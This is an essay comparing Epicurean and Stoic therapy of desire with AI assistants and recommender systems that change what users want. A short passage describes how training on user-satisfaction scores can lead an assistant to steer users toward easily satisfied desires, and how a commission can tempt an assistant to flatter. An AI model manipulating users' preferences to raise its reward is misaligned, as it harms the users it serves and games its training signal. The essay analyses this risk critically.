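# Hellenistic therapy of desire as a model for AI that reshapes wants

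## What it means to treat a desire, and where AI comes in

Philosophers of the Hellenistic age (323–30 BCE) tried to change what their pupils wanted, mostly by argument, and compared this work to a doctor's. Martha Nussbaum's *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) gave the practice its usual modern name. AI systems now change people's wants too, and researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about whether these systems should do so.

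Three schools practised the therapy. Epicurus (341–270 BCE) taught in Athens from 307/06 at a property called the Garden. Three of his letters survive, along with two collections of short sayings and damaged rolls of his main treatise from a villa that Vesuvius buried, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005). Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school around 300 BCE. No complete work by Zeno or his first two successors survives, although the second, Chrysippus, wrote more than 150. The complete Stoic books we have date from the Roman Empire and are chiefly by Seneca, Epictetus and the emperor Marcus Aurelius. The Sceptics took Pyrrho, who wrote nothing, as their model. Most of what we know about their method comes from Sextus Empiricus, who wrote in the late second century CE and was probably a practising doctor. Much of the evidence for all three schools is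 late, and some of it comes from opponents.

The Hellenistic schools held that emotions and desires depend closely on beliefs and change when the beliefs change. Someone who wants a bigger house than her neighbour's, for example, usually believes something about it, perhaps that people will respect her for it and that their respect will make her happy. If she stops believing that, the want ought to fade. Some wants don't depend on belief in this way, such as wanting warmth when cold. A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review identifies the link between belief and desire as the key to Nussbaum's project in her book.

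Epicurus traced extreme desires to the fear of death and of punishment after it. People often don't admit this fear to themselves, but it makes them anxious, and the anxiety produces the desires. So an Epicurean who argues that the soul does not outlive the body may be trying to treat somebody's greed.

Hicks (2016), in *Cultivating What Self?*, reads the schools as tracing the false beliefs mostly to the surrounding culture. The Epicurean tells the unhappy pupil that her culture has accustomed her to pleasures that bring pain, and the Stoic tells her that it has trained her to invest her feelings in things outside her control. Sextus blamed people's rashness in holding beliefs at all. Some desires, such as hunger and thirst, don't depend on beliefs, and Epicurus, who sorted desires into kinds, did not want to argue people out of eating.

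### The medical comparison

Comparing philosophy to medicine was already an old habit by this time. The best-known statement of the comparison survives in Porphyry's *Letter to his wife Marcella*, from the early fourth century CE: "Vain is the word of that philosopher who can ease no mortal trouble" (Alice Zimmern's 1910 translation). The passage goes on to say that medicine is useless unless it cures bodies, and philosophy is useless unless it drives out the troubles of the soul. Porphyry was a Platonist and does not say whom he is quoting, but his letter borrows heavily from other writers, and modern scholars attribute this passage to Epicurus.

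The other schools had their own versions. Chrysippus insisted that there is an art for treating the diseased soul, as there is for the diseased body, and that it is in no way inferior in its theory or in its treatment of individual cases. Sextus described the Sceptic as a lover of humanity who picks the arguments most likely to work on each pupil's complaint. Cicero, speaking for the Stoics, wrote that a sick body needs help from outside, but that people should strive to become able to doctor their own souls. Whether the patient becomes her own doctor or stays in someone else's care matters a good deal.

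Taking the comparison with medicine seriously changes what counts as a good argument. The maker of a therapeutic argument judges it by whether it heals the person who hears it. In Nussbaum's account, its premises should still be true and its logic sound, but an argument can meet both standards and fail as treatment. Cicero brought this charge against the Stoics. He complained that their little syllogisms prick like pins, and that even hearers who assent to them go home in the same condition as they came.

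The comparison also bears on who sets the standard of health. Nussbaum contrasts it with a view she calls Platonic, on which the good is what it is regardless of what any human being needs or wants. She imagines a doctor, trained in heaven on this view, who tells an old woman in crippling pain that her condition is health. Nussbaum objects that the doctor is wrong as well as cruel, because health is part of how a species lives and nobody can define it without examining the lives in question. But patients also make mistakes. They can have an illness with no symptoms yet, or feel fine because they have never felt better. A healer of desires therefore has to start from what the pupil wants and keep the right to tell her that she is mistaken about it. Much of the later argument about authority builds on this combination.

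### What makes an argument therapeutic

Nussbaum lists eight properties one might expect a therapeutic argument to have. Banicki (2015), in *Therapeutic Arguments, Spiritual Exercises, or the Care of the Self*, points out that only three belong to every version of the medical model: the argument has the practical aim of doing the patient good, it responds at some level to the patient's own deep wishes or needs, and it is tailored to the particular case, as a prescription is.

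The schools disagree about the remaining five, each of which has a counterpart in medical practice. Some therapeutic arguments aim at the individual's health and not the community's, just as a doctor treats a patient and not the whole city. Some teachers valued the pupil's practical reasoning as a drug is valued, only as a means to her recovery and not as part of a good life. They took the same attitude to the ordinary virtues of argument, such as consistency and clear definition. Teacher and pupil may also be unequal, like doctor and patient, with one giving instructions and the other following them. Finally, some philosophers discouraged their pupils from looking into other schools, as a doctor may not want a patient to try a rival's remedies at the same time.

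Banicki reads Nussbaum as saying that Epicurean arguments have all five of these features and Stoic arguments have none. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review supports this on one feature, reporting that in Nussbaum's account the Epicurean community was much more hierarchical than the Stoic one, where teacher and pupil met as equals. Sextus, who chose arguments by their effect on the pupil, seems close to the Epicureans, at least on the value of argument.

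If clarity and consistency matter only because they help to cure, as the instrumental view of reason holds, then the therapy gives a healer no reason to prefer a clear argument to a muddled one that cures faster. Nussbaum sees this danger and holds that the philosopher's words must work by giving reasons, not merely as causes. She warns that a therapy that replaces argument with something like a conversion experience has moved towards religious and political manipulation. Definitions of manipulation differ, but a workable one is influence that works by covert or non-rational means and that the person would reject if they were aware of it.

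The French historian Pierre Hadot, whose account Banicki sets beside Nussbaum's, disagreed that argument was the main instrument. He held that ancient philosophy was a way of life built from "spiritual exercises", practices that engaged imagination and feeling along with reason, and that theory was secondary. Cato the Younger, for example, wrote and taught nothing, yet people considered him a model Stoic. Nussbaum replies that popular religion and astrology also offer techniques for working on oneself, and that what set the philosophers apart was their commitment to sound argument. The two views are closer than they seem, since she counts storytelling and memory aids among the ways an argument can work. The difference still matters for AI, because a chat assistant can produce arguments at any hour, but it is far less clear whether it can supply anything like a way of life.

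The evidence is another worry. Bernard Williams observed in his *London Review of Books* essay *Do Not Disturb* that even after scholars have reconstructed the doctrines, they still have to connect them to what the teachers actually did, including how they behaved and how, and under what conditions, they treated someone who came for help. The surviving texts contain plenty of doctrine and advice but nothing like a set of case records, so nobody can say how often the treatment worked.

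### Preferences, and three ways an AI system can change them

Alignment researchers seldom speak of desires. They speak of preferences, and by a preference they usually mean a ranking of one option above another. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, explain the difference as psychologists draw it: a desire points at a single object with a certain intensity, while a preference compares alternatives. (Their own definition is looser and takes in any mental process, conscious or not, that produces liking or disliking.)

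Economists often infer preferences from choices. But a man who takes cake instead of an apple may prefer cake, or he may have meant to take the apple and weakened. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it. The observer must also assume something about what people ought to want.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who have racist instincts and wish they did not. They use a separate term, "preference-change preference", for views about how one's preferences should form, such as being willing to be talked out of a taste but not tricked out of it. Both are meta-preferences in the wider sense of the word, and neither automatically takes priority over other preferences. A faint wish to like opera does not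 obviously outweigh a strong dislike of it, and Franklin and colleagues make the same point about weak meta-preferences in general.

Sometimes a user asks an AI system to help change her desires, such as losing her taste for cigarettes or no longer craving her phone. This is the closest case to a pupil joining Epicurus's Garden, because the person whose desire will change has a meta-preference for the change and has said so.

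Commercial systems can also change what people want. A recommender system, the software that picks which songs or products to show someone, serves the platform that runs it. Franklin and colleagues describe the platform's aim as behaviour, such as a click, a purchase or a longer visit. People do what they like, but they also come to like what they have been doing. A system that uses last week's clicks to choose this week's offers can therefore set off a loop in which the user's tastes drift, even if the platform intended only to make a sale. Many platforms have also stopped using explicit ratings as an input because ratings predict behaviour less well, which removes one of the few ways users could object.

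Training can produce an AI that changes what people want even when its developer has no interest in changing it. Developers score an AI system's outputs with a reward function, a rule that stands in for what people want, and adjust the system towards whatever scores well. Suppose the score is how often users say they are satisfied. An assistant satisfies a user who wants to learn the violin on four evenings out of ten. If she came to want short funny videos instead, it could satisfy her on nine. Any tendency to steer people from violins to videos will raise the score, and training will strengthen that tendency although nobody chose it. Researchers have built formal models of this incentive, but the example is enough to show why Franklin and colleagues think that an AI built to fulfil human preferences as far as possible is not safely aligned if it can also change those preferences.

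In practice the causes mix. A company can write its commercial aim into the reward function, and a user can ask for help from a system already shaped by both.

### The woman who shops at night

Nussbaum invented a pupil, Nikidion, and sent her to each school to see how it would treat her. A similar character is useful for thinking about AI, such as a woman who shops online every night for clothes she does not wear. She asks her AI assistant, whose maker earns a commission on what she buys, to help her stop wanting the clothes.

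Unusually, she has asked to be rid of her desire to buy clothes. Blocking the shopping sites would stop the purchases but leave the desire intact. Her purchases reveal a steady preference for buying, while her request states a meta-preference against it. A recommender that learned only from her purchases would have no record of that meta-preference and would show her more clothes. The commission gives the maker a reason to let that happen. What the assistant learns in training depends on what the maker rewards. If the maker rewarded pleasant conversations, the assistant might learn to sympathise with her warmly and then help her find the right size.

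An Epicurean or a Stoic would start by asking what she believes about the clothes. Perhaps she thinks the next coat will turn her into someone people notice, which is a belief they could examine. Or perhaps she is tired and the phone is in her hand, in which case it is harder to see what an argument would correct.

Very little published work connects the ancient schools with the alignment literature. An assistant's maker might reasonably take the Hellenistic teachers as a model, because they had detailed views about which wants harm people, spent centuries working on ways to loosen them, and taught pupils who, like this woman, wanted to live better. But in the Epicurean version of the therapy, the healer knows better than the patient, values arguments for their effect and would rather she did not consult anyone else, much like a manipulative shop assistant working on commission. The Stoics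 rejected all of these features, so whether the schools offer a model, a warning or both may depend on the school.

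## The Epicurean view, that desires without a limit should be removed

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, a short summary of his ethics for a follower, Epicurus divided desires into natural and groundless ones. Some natural desires, such as hunger, are necessary for staying alive, for ridding the body of discomfort or for being happy. Other natural desires are unnecessary, such as wanting steak when beans would do. Groundless desires, which translators also call vain or empty, include the desires for fame and political power. They rest on false beliefs and have no natural limit, so no one can fully satisfy them.

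Epicurus was fairly tolerant of all desires except the empty ones. In the *Vatican Sayings*, a collection of his short remarks that Peter Saint-Andre translated in 2010, he tells his followers to persuade nature rather than force it. They should satisfy the necessary desires, and the other natural ones where this does no harm, but sharply reject the harmful ones.

### The limit of pleasure

Epicurus thought that pleasure was the only thing good in itself, yet he advised people to want less. These views are compatible because he thought pleasure had an upper limit. In the *Principal Doctrines*, forty brief statements of his teaching, he put that limit at the removal of all pain. Once the pain of lacking something has gone, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot increase.

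Suppose a hungry woman eats a loaf of bread. She enjoys eating it, a pleasure scholars call kinetic. Epicurus counted her freedom from hunger afterwards as a pleasure too, a static one, and the greatest her body can have. Most people would call that condition neutral. If she had eaten steak, she would have enjoyed a different taste but ended up in the same condition.

Mitsis (1988), in *Pleasure, Happiness, and Desire*, raises the natural objection that someone who prefers white bread has a more pleasant meal with white bread than with brown. Epicurus has to deny this, and Mitsis traces the denial to a further requirement, that our happiness must be in our own control. Her happiness would depend on the supply of white bread unless brown bread pleased her just as much. The Epicurean view of pleasure therefore rests partly on a concern for security, and a person who would happily take more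 risk for more enjoyment has little reason so far to accept it.

The mind's pleasure also has a limit, which is tranquillity, the absence of fear, anxiety and regret. Epicurus ranked it above bodily pleasure because the body feels only the present, while the mind also remembers the past and anticipates the future. O'Keefe (2020) points out in *Epicurean Advice for the Modern Consumer* that an empty desire can therefore harm even people who can afford to satisfy it, because they worry that one day they won't be able to.

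### When a natural desire turns empty

Epicurus sorted desires by more than their objects. According to Principal Doctrine 26, a desire that brings no pain when it goes unmet is unnecessary, and people can easily drop it if the object is hard to get or seems likely to do harm. Principal Doctrine 30 covers natural but unnecessary desires that people pursue intensely and can't easily drop. Epicurus blamed this intensity on a groundless opinion they hold, not on the nature of the desire.

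O'Keefe uses Thai food as an example. If he likes it and a friend brings him some soup, he has no reason to refuse. If there isn't any, the desire should pass. But suppose he comes to believe that fancy food is part of the good life, and then takes the only permanent academic job he is offered, in rural Minnesota, more than an hour's drive from a decent Thai restaurant. He eats scrambled eggs in the local diner and curses the place. He wants the same soup as before, but the desire is now empty because a false belief keeps it going when he can't satisfy it. A list of what someone eats or buys would not show whether the desire is empty.

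Epicurus also left his followers a test, number 71 of the Vatican Sayings. They should ask of every desire what will happen to them if they get what they want, and what will happen if they don't. Someone who needs a meal will stop being hungry if she gets it and will suffer if she doesn't. Someone who wants a particular soup will have a pleasant evening whether or not she gets it. Someone who wants to be admired will find that other people are admired more, even if she gets her wish.

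The test is hard to apply to oneself, because people do suffer when an empty desire goes unmet. The man in the diner is plainly miserable. Asked what will happen if he never eats Thai food again, he might sincerely answer that it will be awful, and a starving man would say the same about bread. The Epicurean has to reply that the first man's misery comes from a belief and would end if he gave up the belief. But he can't tell this just from how bad he feels. He needs to know something about human needs in general, or to have someone with him who does.

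Scholars disagree about how far Epicurus tolerated luxury. He once asked a friend for a small pot of cheese so that he could have a feast, and he thought that the people who need luxury least enjoy it most. But people get used to luxuries, so a taste that was once easy to drop may become hard to drop. O'Keefe finds the school's attitude more negative than positive. He counts himself and Mitsis among those who read the Epicureans as suspicious of luxury, and John Cooper among those who read them as more permissive. Even on the suspicious reading, Epicureans did not admire poverty. Metrodorus, a close associate of Epicurus, criticised the Cynics, a rival movement, for living without any provision for the future. He thought some effort to secure the necessities was worth the trouble, as it is with health.

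### The treatment

A person can know the classification and agree that status is worthless, yet still want it, so the school combined several methods to cure such desires. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from Philodemus, an Epicurean from Syria who studied in Athens and taught in Italy in the first century BCE. His works survive among the charred rolls from the buried villa.

The teacher first had to find out what was wrong. Augustin (2011), in *Patient-Relativity and the Efficacy of Epicurean Therapy*, a master's thesis that relies heavily on Philodemus, describes how pupils made this difficult. Some hid their faults out of shame. Others thought they were better people than the teacher, or mistook a fault for ordinary behaviour not worth mentioning. The teacher therefore worked by conjecture, from signs, likely causes and what other pupils told him. Philodemus accepted that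 even a perfectly wise teacher would sometimes misjudge a case.

The Epicureans then used both general and particular arguments. Epicurus's general argument about death is that it cannot harm the living, because it hasn't happened to them, or the dead, because they no longer exist. Anyone who accepts this should have no special fear of dying at sea, but Philodemus still argued against that fear separately. He said that a person can also drown in a bathtub, and that being eaten by fish is no worse than being eaten by maggots. O'Keefe explains the separate argument by pointing out that people hold inconsistent beliefs. They can accept a general truth and still make an exception for the case that frightens them. Similarly, someone may agree that possessions don't bring happiness but feel sure that this particular car would.

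Pupils also had to be able to recall the doctrines when they needed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Epicurus wrote his letters and sayings so that followers could easily remember them. He told Menoeceus to practise the precepts day and night, alone and with a like-minded companion. *Notes from Athens*, a chapter of the book *Listening to the Philosophers*, raises the worry that learning summaries by heart, which let a beginner see the whole system at once, also let him take in a ready-made philosophy without using his own reason.

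Besides studying the arguments, the pupil got used to living simply. Epicurus thought that a plain diet was enough for health, made people less afraid of bad luck, and put them in a better position to enjoy an occasional expensive meal. According to Seneca, Epicurus boasted that he could feed himself for less than an obol, a small coin, while Metrodorus, who had made less progress, needed a whole one.

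Philodemus used vivid imagery to treat people who did not think they were ill. In *On Anger* he describes angry men who blunder into walls and ditches like drunks, and who end up in exile because they have maimed or killed someone. He called this setting the disease before the patient's eyes, and thought it could succeed where calm reasoning about the effects of anger had failed. The teacher chose images to suit the person, often comparing him with someone who had behaved similarly and come to harm. In Augustin's account, this usually served to make the patient want treatment, and the false belief was removed later.

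Friends gave the pupil company in which simple living was normal, and removed a motive for getting rich. Many people pile up money because they fear the future, and someone who can count on her friends in hard times has less to fear. Epicurus considered friendship by far the greatest of the things that wisdom provides for a happy life.

Epicureans also expected friends to criticise each other. Philodemus's *On Frank Criticism* consists of his notes on lectures by Zeno of Sidon (not the Stoic Zeno), who headed the Epicurean school in Athens. Pupils disclosed their own faults and reported those of others, and teachers sometimes admitted faults too. Glad, in his *Introduction to Philodemus' On Frank Criticism*, describes a largely cooperative system in which those who criticised others might later be criticised themselves. Teachers mixed praise with blame for some pupils, and used blame alone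 for those who would not otherwise listen. Philodemus preferred gentleness and treated frankness as the opposite of flattery.

*Notes from Athens* gives a darker picture, based on Daniel Delattre's newer ordering of the papyrus fragments. Teachers criticised pupils in front of the group, and some pupils couldn't listen because they thought the others were laughing at them. Some reported their friends to win the teacher's favour. Philodemus compares the teacher to a horse trainer, but says the trainer of men cannot put up with disobedience and will try a second or third time. The papyrus also contains many warnings to teachers about arrogance and excessive harshness, from which *Notes from Athens* infers that teachers had already behaved this way. That seems a fair inference, though the warnings don't show how common the abuse was, and only about half of the roll survives.

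### Arguments made to fit the patient

Augustin's main thesis is that Epicurean arguments are relative to the patient. The teacher designs an argument for a particular person or audience, and its success depends on what it does for them. If the general argument about death leaves someone as frightened as before, it was the wrong argument for that person, just as a plaster cast is the wrong treatment for a fracture that needs surgery. A poorly chosen argument could also do harm, and Philodemus warned that frank criticism might even leave a pupil incurable.

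This explains well why Philodemus repeated himself about death at sea, but it is a less convincing defence of the arguments themselves. Whether death harms the person who dies doesn't depend on who is listening, and a critic can know who the audience was and still think the premises fail to support the conclusion.

Augustin agrees with Nussbaum that the school valued clarity and consistency only as means to a cure, but he denies that a teacher could therefore say anything that worked. He draws a parallel with justice, which Epicurus also valued only for its usefulness. Epicurus still advised against ever acting unjustly, because a wrongdoer can never be certain of escaping detection and so never stops being afraid. Augustin argues that a teacher likewise can never use a fallacious or garbled argument, because the cure requires sound reasoning.

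That rule does more to keep the patient's reasoning logical than to ensure that its premises are true. Philodemus was willing to compare an angry man to gods who took revenge, although Epicureans held that the gods never feel anger. Such an argument can be clear and consistent even when the teacher believes its premise is false. Augustin says that Epicureans typically used such arguments to bring people to treatment, but people at that stage have not yet agreed to be treated. Nussbaum bases her charge that the school was authoritarian on features like this one.

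### Advertising and the sports car

O'Keefe thinks the diagnosis fits modern consumers even better than it fitted Epicurus's contemporaries. Many of the things people buy are positional goods, which they value at least partly because they have more or better ones than other people. A man may buy a sports car for the leather seats and the acceleration, but also to show drivers of ordinary cars that he can afford it. A seat can eventually be comfortable enough, but the desire to be ahead of others has no limit, because somebody always has a more expensive car or more of them.

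Advertisers encourage such desires with images, the same tool that Philodemus used against anger. A beer commercial shows witty, attractive people looking at each other with beers in their hands, but gives no argument for buying beer. O'Keefe concludes that people will struggle to reduce their desires while they see such images all day and work beside colleagues who talk about their bonuses, so an Epicurean would change people's surroundings as well as their beliefs.

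He supports this with psychological research up to 2019. Psychologists define materialism as a set of beliefs, including that possessions bring happiness and that success means having them. These beliefs are close to what Epicurus meant by groundless opinion. Many studies have found that more materialistic people are less happy, but most of this evidence is correlational, and unhappy people may simply turn to shopping. A study by Michel and colleagues gives slightly better evidence of causation. Using data on about a million Europeans, they found that life satisfaction fell after a country's spending on advertising rose. In an experiment by Lambert and colleagues, people induced to feel grateful became more satisfied with life and then less materialistic, but only briefly. None of these studies tests the Epicurean treatment as a whole.

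O'Keefe also considers the complaint that an economy of Epicureans would collapse, and gives two replies on their behalf. The first is that a few people opting out won't ruin an economy, and it would be foolish to make oneself miserable for its sake. The second is that if everybody became wise, they would have far fewer things but would cooperate to produce enough for their needs. The second reply is much more hopeful, and it rests on a prediction that nobody has been able to check, made by a later Epicurean, Diogenes of Oenoanda.

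### Treating the woman who shops at night

O'Keefe writes about commercials and Facebook, not AI assistants, so applying the treatment to the woman who buys clothes she doesn't wear takes some extrapolation. An Epicurean assistant would start by asking the two questions of Vatican Saying 71 about the next coat in her basket. If her only coat has worn through, she will be cold without a new one, and the assistant should help her buy it. If she just likes the colour, she can enjoy the coat if it is cheap and forget about it if it has sold out. But if she thinks the coat will finally make people notice her, the assistant should work on that belief.

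It could give her the general argument that no amount of being noticed is enough, then apply it to this coat and the nine parcels before it. It could agree with her on a short sentence to repeat when she opens the shopping app at eleven at night, and suggest that she wear only what she already owns for a month. If she doubted that she had a problem, it could ask her to picture the unworn clothes with the labels still on. It would also encourage her to tell a friend what she is doing, since an Epicurean would not expect her to manage alone.

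Frankness would be harder to build into an assistant. One that soothes her and then finds the right size is a flatterer in Philodemus's sense. Epicurean teachers also disclosed their own faults, so the assistant would have to tell her that its maker earns a commission on what she buys. It is difficult to see how the maker could keep the commission and still offer the treatment.

The assistant would refuse to promote anything for its status, such as a limited-edition bag that appeals mainly because other people can't get one. It would not use pictures of admired people to make the user want things, or encourage her to chase followers or a fortune. It would not object to shopping itself. Its designers would have to take a side in the scholars' dispute about luxury. On the permissive reading, the assistant could mention a nice scarf on sale if she would be content without it, while on the suspicious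 reading it would not mention the scarf, because she might get used to such luxuries.

An Epicurean assistant would require strong assumptions about human nature. Its makers would have to assume that people share a small set of needs, that these needs have a limit, and that going beyond the limit adds variety but no happiness. They would also have to assume that beliefs sustain the remaining desires, and that people want peace of mind most, whether or not they would put it this way. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that any system that infers preferences from behaviour needs some assumptions of this kind, but the Epicurean ones are unusually specific, so they could be more wrong than most.

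### Where nature draws the line

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick doubted that anyone could separate natural impulses from unnatural ones in a way that would guide choice. In a passage Mitsis quotes, he observes that people who try usually use "natural" to mean either what is common or what comes early in life. He saw no reason to think nature dislikes the exceptional or prefers the earlier to the later. For example, a wish to play the violin is fairly rare and no baby has it, but that hardly shows something is wrong with it. The historian of philosophy A. A. Long raised a simpler objection, that what is good for one person can be bad for another.

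Mitsis replies that Epicurus knew people want different things. His standard was what the human constitution needs, and neither popularity nor age settles that. Anyone without food or warmth will suffer, whatever they believe, while the man in the diner suffers only because of what he believes. This distinction is real, at least at the extremes, but it is less helpful in the middle. Someone who cannot make music for a year may be unhappy without holding any false belief about music, and it isn't obvious whether music is a need for her or an unusually persistent luxury.

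In such cases the Epicurean can appeal to control instead. Even people who live for enjoyment care about their future enjoyment, so they have a reason not to develop desires that they can't restrain and that luck can frustrate. Feeling content is not enough, because a person who is mistaken about the source of her contentment does not really control it. Mitsis thinks the whole dispute between Epicurus and the pleasure-seeker is ultimately about this requirement of control, and he doubts that an appeal to pleasure alone can justify it.

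The requirement also raises a new problem, since Mitsis asks why, if wants that are easy to satisfy are safer, we shouldn't keep only those. Plato had already suggested that a consistent hedonist would have to call a contented jellyfish happy. Epicurus advised a friend who hoped to make young Pythocles rich to reduce Pythocles' desires instead of adding to his money. An AI system that scores well whenever its user is satisfied has a similar incentive to favor users who want little. The Epicurean can answer that the teacher, unlike the system, is serving the pupil's real needs rather than a score. That answer works only if the teacher, or the assistant's maker, has drawn up the right list of needs.

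## The Stoic view, that a desire changes when the person tests the judgement behind it

The Stoics thought virtue was the only good thing, so their list of what people need was much shorter than Epicurus's. They looked for the cure in the pupil's own judgement. They held that a person desires something by accepting a claim that it is worth having, and that the desire ends when she stops accepting that claim.

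### From impression to impulse

Suppose a waiter offers two people a glass of Merlot at breakfast, and only one of them reaches for it. Shogry uses this example in *Psychological Disease and Action-Guiding Impressions in Early Stoicism* to explain how the early Stoics thought a person comes to act. The person first has an impression, which is how the wine appears to her. An adult can put the content of her impressions into a sentence, and those that lead to action have roughly the form "it is fitting for me to drink this glass of wine". If she assents, meaning that she accepts the sentence as true, she has an impulse, a movement of the mind towards drinking, and reaches for the glass. The Stoics held that an adult never has an impulse without assenting, and that assenting to this kind of impression always produces one.

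Zeno illustrated the first two steps with his hand, open for the impression and closing for assent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind*.

Plato and Aristotle explained inner conflict by dividing the soul, so that a non-rational part could oppose reason. Most Stoics (Posidonius was the best-known exception) denied that adults have such a part. They thought someone who both wants wine and wants to refuse it has one mind that switches between two judgements. Chrysippus's example was Euripides' Medea, who keeps changing her mind. On this theory, people can't excuse an act by saying a craving made them do it, but it also means their whole mind can respond to reasons.

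Other people can therefore affect a desire only indirectly. A teacher can hide the wine, describe it differently or argue that it isn't worth having, but he can't withdraw the pupil's assent for her.

One objection to this view is that people don't seem to decide to have cravings. Seneca answers a similar objection about anger in *To Novatus on Anger*. He says that a man who thinks he has been insulted feels a jolt he can't prevent, but becomes angry only when his mind accepts that he has been wronged and should take revenge. In a chapter in the Gifford Archives, the historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji adds that even the Stoic wise person blushes and feels such shocks, which reason can at best weaken. On this view, the brief excitement a shopper feels when she sees a coat is not yet a desire for it. This distinction makes the theory more believable but also harder to test, because a Stoic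 can always classify a feeling that persists despite argument as one of these involuntary reactions.

Shogry argues that a person's settled opinions also affect which impressions she has. A trained musician hears that a melody is in the Dorian mode, while a beginner hears only that it sounds sad. False opinions distort impressions in a similar way. To someone who has long believed that wine is extremely worth having, a glass at breakfast seems fitting. Someone who loves money wouldn't consider the wine, but it might occur to him not to tip the waiter. In *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero describes how such opinions take hold. If someone wants money and doesn't quickly apply reason to the desire, it gets into his veins and turns into greed, a sickness that becomes incurable with time.

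If Shogry is right, a person needs to do more than test impressions as they arrive, because her earlier judgements have already shaped them. Other people and their products also affect which impressions she has to test. A shopping app that shows her the same coat forty times leaves her free to assent or not, but it gives her forty chances to assent wrongly.

### Passions, good feelings and things that make no difference

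The Stoics called an impulse that has gone wrong a passion, and described it as excessive, as disobedient to reason, as a false judgement and as a fluttering of the soul. These descriptions can all apply to a woman grieving over stolen jewellery. She believes that something genuinely bad has happened to her, which the Stoics considered false. She reacts more strongly than the loss deserves, ignores reasons not to, and feels the disturbance in her chest. Chrysippus compared a person in this state to someone running downhill who can't stop when she wants to.

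The Stoics divide passions into four kinds, according to whether the object seems good or bad and whether it is present or still to come. Three have healthy counterparts, called good feelings, in which the judgement is true and the impulse is no stronger than it should be.

| How the thing appears | Passion | Good feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Good, still to come | Appetite | Wish |
| Good, already present | Pleasure | Joy |
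| Bad, still to come | Fear | Caution |
| Bad, already present | Distress | None |

Distress has no counterpart among the good feelings because a wise person can always respond well to what happens, so nothing really bad is ever present to her. Only the wise have good feelings, and the Stoics thought hardly anybody was wise. They classed most of what people ordinarily call desire, such as wanting money or fame, as appetite.

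The Stoics called wealth, health and reputation "indifferent" because they thought that having them makes no difference to whether a person is happy. Health is still a "preferred" indifferent, which means that it suits human nature and people normally have reason to take it over illness when they can. In the Stoics' terms, a person "chooses" what is good but only "selects" an indifferent. A Stoic can therefore select a warm coat, and pay a little more for one that will last, but she goes wrong if she thinks that having it will make her happier.

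This view is more extreme than the Epicurean one. Epicurus thought that someone who is cold needs a coat to be happy, and a Stoic would deny even that. Most people who want help with a desire don't believe that only virtue is good, so the Stoics had to decide whether to convince them of that first.

### The two judgements, and which to treat first

The Stoics worked out this view mainly for grief. As Cicero explains, a grieving person judges both that something very bad has happened and that it is right, or even her duty, to be upset about it.

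Cicero supports the second judgement with several examples. Mourners who catch themselves being cheerful scold themselves and go back to lamenting, and parents punish children who are playful while the family is in mourning. When Pompey's friends saw him dying of his wounds, they thought only of escape and urged on the rowers, then began to grieve when they reached Tyre. Serious philosophers know that they are not yet wise, which by Stoic standards is the worst thing that can be wrong with anyone, but they don't weep about it because nobody thinks they ought to. These examples show that expectations affect how people mourn. They are weaker evidence that grief itself depends on a sense of duty, since Pompey's friends may just have been too frightened to feel anything else.

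A desire has the same two parts. The person judges that something would be good to have, and that it is fitting for her to pursue it. People can make the first judgement without the second, as when they admire a neighbour's garden but feel no urge to have one. Few shoppers think they have a duty to want a coat, but many think they deserve a treat or would be foolish to miss a sale, and advertisers encourage both thoughts.

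Cleanthes, who led the school between Zeno and Chrysippus, thought the comforter's only task was to prove that the supposed evil was not an evil at all. Chrysippus thought the main task was to remove the belief that one ought to grieve.

Cicero objects that Cleanthes' treatment requires too much. Anyone who could persuade a mourner that nothing is bad except vice would have cured her of foolishness as well as grief, and a funeral is a poor time to attempt that. He also objects that some people are upset about real evils. Socrates once convinced the aristocrat Alcibiades that he was no better than a porter, and Alcibiades wept and begged Socrates to make him a man of virtue. Cleanthes himself counted lack of virtue as the only bad thing, so he could hardly have told Alcibiades that nothing was wrong.

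Chrysippus's approach is also safer if the argument fails. Cicero imagines a man who is miserable because he is poor. If the comforter argues that poverty is not an evil and fails to convince him, the comforter seems to have admitted that the man has good reason to be miserable. If the comforter argues instead that misery is the wrong response even to real misfortune, the man need not change his mind about poverty. Cicero likewise says that a healer should address a craving and leave aside whether its object is good, even when the object is virtue. Arguing about the object's value can remove the false opinion along with the craving, but Cicero says that it seldom succeeds.

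He still thought that Chrysippus's method, though based on the truth, was difficult to use with someone in distress, because it is hard to persuade a grieving woman that she grieves only because she thinks she should.

### Helping someone without sharing her view of the good

Chrysippus also gave advice about patients who belonged to other schools, or to none. It survives in two passages of Origen's *Against Celsus*, a Christian reply to a pagan critic. Philosophers at the time disagreed about whether the good was pleasure, virtue alone, or three kinds of goods. Chrysippus advised the healer to treat a passion without first settling this question. In the fuller passage, he warns that a healer who stops to overthrow the patient's opinions may miss the moment when he could have cured her. If she thinks pleasure is the highest good, he should show her that passions are a mistake even on that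 view.

Origen was using Chrysippus to argue against Celsus, which might have biased his account. But Cicero describes much the same method, with a similar list of rival views about the good, so Origen's account is probably reliable. The two writers are harder to reconcile on timing, since Cicero says that Chrysippus advised against treating a passion while it is fresh. Perhaps Chrysippus meant that the healer should wait for the first shock to pass and then treat the passion without stopping to debate values.

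Chrysippus's advice is a useful precedent for anyone who has to help people with very different values, as the makers of an AI assistant do. The helper reasons from what the patient already believes, in the form "if pleasure is what matters, then look at how much pleasure you lose to this craving". He can say this honestly without accepting the premise, and he doesn't have to pretend to be neutral about everything.

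One limit of the method is that it assumes every reasonable view of the good condemns passion, which was not true even in antiquity. Aristotle's followers thought that moderate anger and grief were natural and useful, and wanted to limit these passions rather than eliminate them. A collector who enjoys longing for a rare stamp as much as owning it has no reason to want a cure. Chrysippus does not require the patient to hold a particular view of the good, but he does assume that her passion is a disease. The treatment also leaves her underlying beliefs in place, so a woman who still thinks that beautiful things will make her happy can lose her craving for one coat and develop another for a pair of boots.

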